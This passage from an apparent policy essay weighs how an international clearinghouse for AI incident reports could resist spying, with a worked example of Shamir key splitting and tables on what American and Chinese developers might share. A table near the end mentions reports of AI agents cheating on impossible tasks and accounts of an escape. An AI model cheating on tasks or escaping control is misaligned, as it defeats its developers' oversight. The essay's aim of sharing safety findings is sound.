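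Outside auditors should be able to start an investigation without the director's permission. That power might have settled the allegations at ICAO. Auditors also need to examine the equipment. GPDel believes that Crypto AG never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, partly because those authorities could check the machines' security or even influence their design. American and Chinese engineers should have that same access to the clearinghouse's software. Auditors can do much of their work from records of who opened which file, without reading the reports.

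| Threat | Main safeguards | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Collect less, delete names early, divide the archive's key | Reports that arrive while the intruder is inside |
| Staff working for a government | Few people see names, and records show who opened each file | An informant among those few people |
| Capture | Limits on funding, published donors, fixed terms, outside audit | Hidden owners and private favours |
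| Host-state pressure | Headquarters agreement, keys held in several countries | Secret access by the host's intelligence service, and sanctions |

### Dividing the key among five people

Staff could encrypt the archive and divide the key among five people so that any three can reconstruct it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this, which works because three points determine a parabola.

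Suppose the key is 7. A computer picks a random parabola that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as y = x² + 2x + 7. It gives each holder one point on the curve and erases the formula.

| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret number (y) | 10 | 15 | 22 | 31 | 42 |

Together, holders 1, 2 and 3 can see that their numbers rise by 5 and then by 7. On this curve each step grows by the same amount, so the step before must have been 3, and the value at zero, which is the key, is 10 − 3 = 7. Holders 1 and 2 have only the numbers 10 and 15. A parabola through those two points could have any value at zero, so together they know nothing about the key.

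No country should hold the three keys needed to open the archive. If two holders were American, two Chinese and one Swiss, Washington would need to win over only the Swiss holder. It is safer to choose one holder each from the United States, China, Switzerland, Singapore and Brazil. If Chinese holders would never help Washington and each Swiss, Singaporean or Brazilian holder had an independent 10% chance of giving in, Washington's chance of opening the archive would be 10% with the first arrangement and 2.8% with the second. However, the second arrangement would let the Swiss, Singaporean and Brazilian holders open the archive together without American or Chinese consent.

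Dividing the key protects the archive from a thief who copies the disks, a court that can compel only one holder, and a government that has bribed one or two holders. The archive also stays readable if two holders die or resign. But three holders acting together can read everything, and dividing the key is useless if the encryption is weak, as it was in some of Crypto AG's machines.

A divided key also doesn't protect a report that staff have open on their screens, or one that an intruder can open by posing as staff, as happened at the ICRC. An urgent warning can't wait for three people on different continents to unlock it, so the newest and most dangerous reports would usually be outside the archive that the key protects. A divided key can't stop readers from working out who sent a published report from its contents, either.

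### Is a compromised clearinghouse worse than none?

If there were no clearinghouse, developers would at least know that nobody was protecting their reports. A compromised one might persuade them to hand over secrets that they would otherwise have kept. Whether that makes it worse than none depends on what they send. Suppose members would send these reports in a year:

| Report | Number | Benefit of each | Damage from each if the rival government reads it |
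|---|---|---|---|
| Finding about agents' behaviour | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Unrepaired software flaw | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| New dangerous capability | 1 | 2 | 10 |

If members send everything and nobody is spying, they gain 42. If the rival government reads it all, they lose 60 and end up 18 worse off than with no clearinghouse. If they send only the findings about behaviour, they gain 30 without a spy and 20 with a spy. With these numbers, a compromised clearinghouse is worse than none only if members send everything. Sending everything is the better policy only if the chance of compromise is below 24%.

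Members could not estimate that chance with much confidence. Crypto AG's owners kept their secret for decades, so the absence of a known leak would be weak evidence that spies were not reading the reports. Some of the damage would happen even without a clearinghouse. A Chinese developer must already tell its government about flaws in its own products, and a spy could steal the information directly from the companies.

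The calculation also assumes that the spy only reads. Someone who controlled the servers could withhold a warning, recommend a repair that created a vulnerability, or send members malicious software, as hackers reportedly did from ICAO's servers. A clearinghouse compromised this way could be worse than none, even if members sent it only harmless reports. The clearinghouse should therefore send warnings as plain text without attachments, and two people in different countries should digitally sign each one. Senders could compare published notices with their submissions, and members should test repairs before installing them.

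### What to send if the rival reads everything

The cautious rule is for each developer to assume that the other country's government will see the whole report and the sender's name. A fair amount would still be safe to send:

| Report | American developer | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software that criminals already use | Yes | Yes, if officials allow it |
| Flaw in shared software | After the repair; until then, only to the maker | The same |
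| Agents cheating on impossible tasks | Yes, without the training method | Yes, without the training method |
| Account of an escape | After repairs, and without victims' data | Only if it could accept Washington knowing its name |
| New dangerous capability | Only when it is already public, with advice on defences | The same |
| Full logs, training methods or unreleased models' abilities | No | No |

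American and Chinese developers would withhold information for somewhat different reasons. American companies have already publicly admitted several break-ins, so they have less to fear from Beijing learning their names than from it learning technical details. A Chinese developer might lose more if its name were revealed, because it would risk new American restrictions.

Anonymity could still have some value under this assumption. An intelligence agency that stole the names would probably hide the theft to keep its access, so a sender's commercial rivals might never learn who had sent the information. But no developer could rely on that, and each should send only what it could defend if its name came out.

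Much of what passes this test could also go on a public blog. The clearinghouse would still be useful for reports that a developer could let a foreign government read but would want to keep from criminals, such as the details of a newly repaired flaw. Many users take weeks to install a repair, so the clearinghouse could give the details to the engineers who need to check their systems, and publish them only after most users had installed it.
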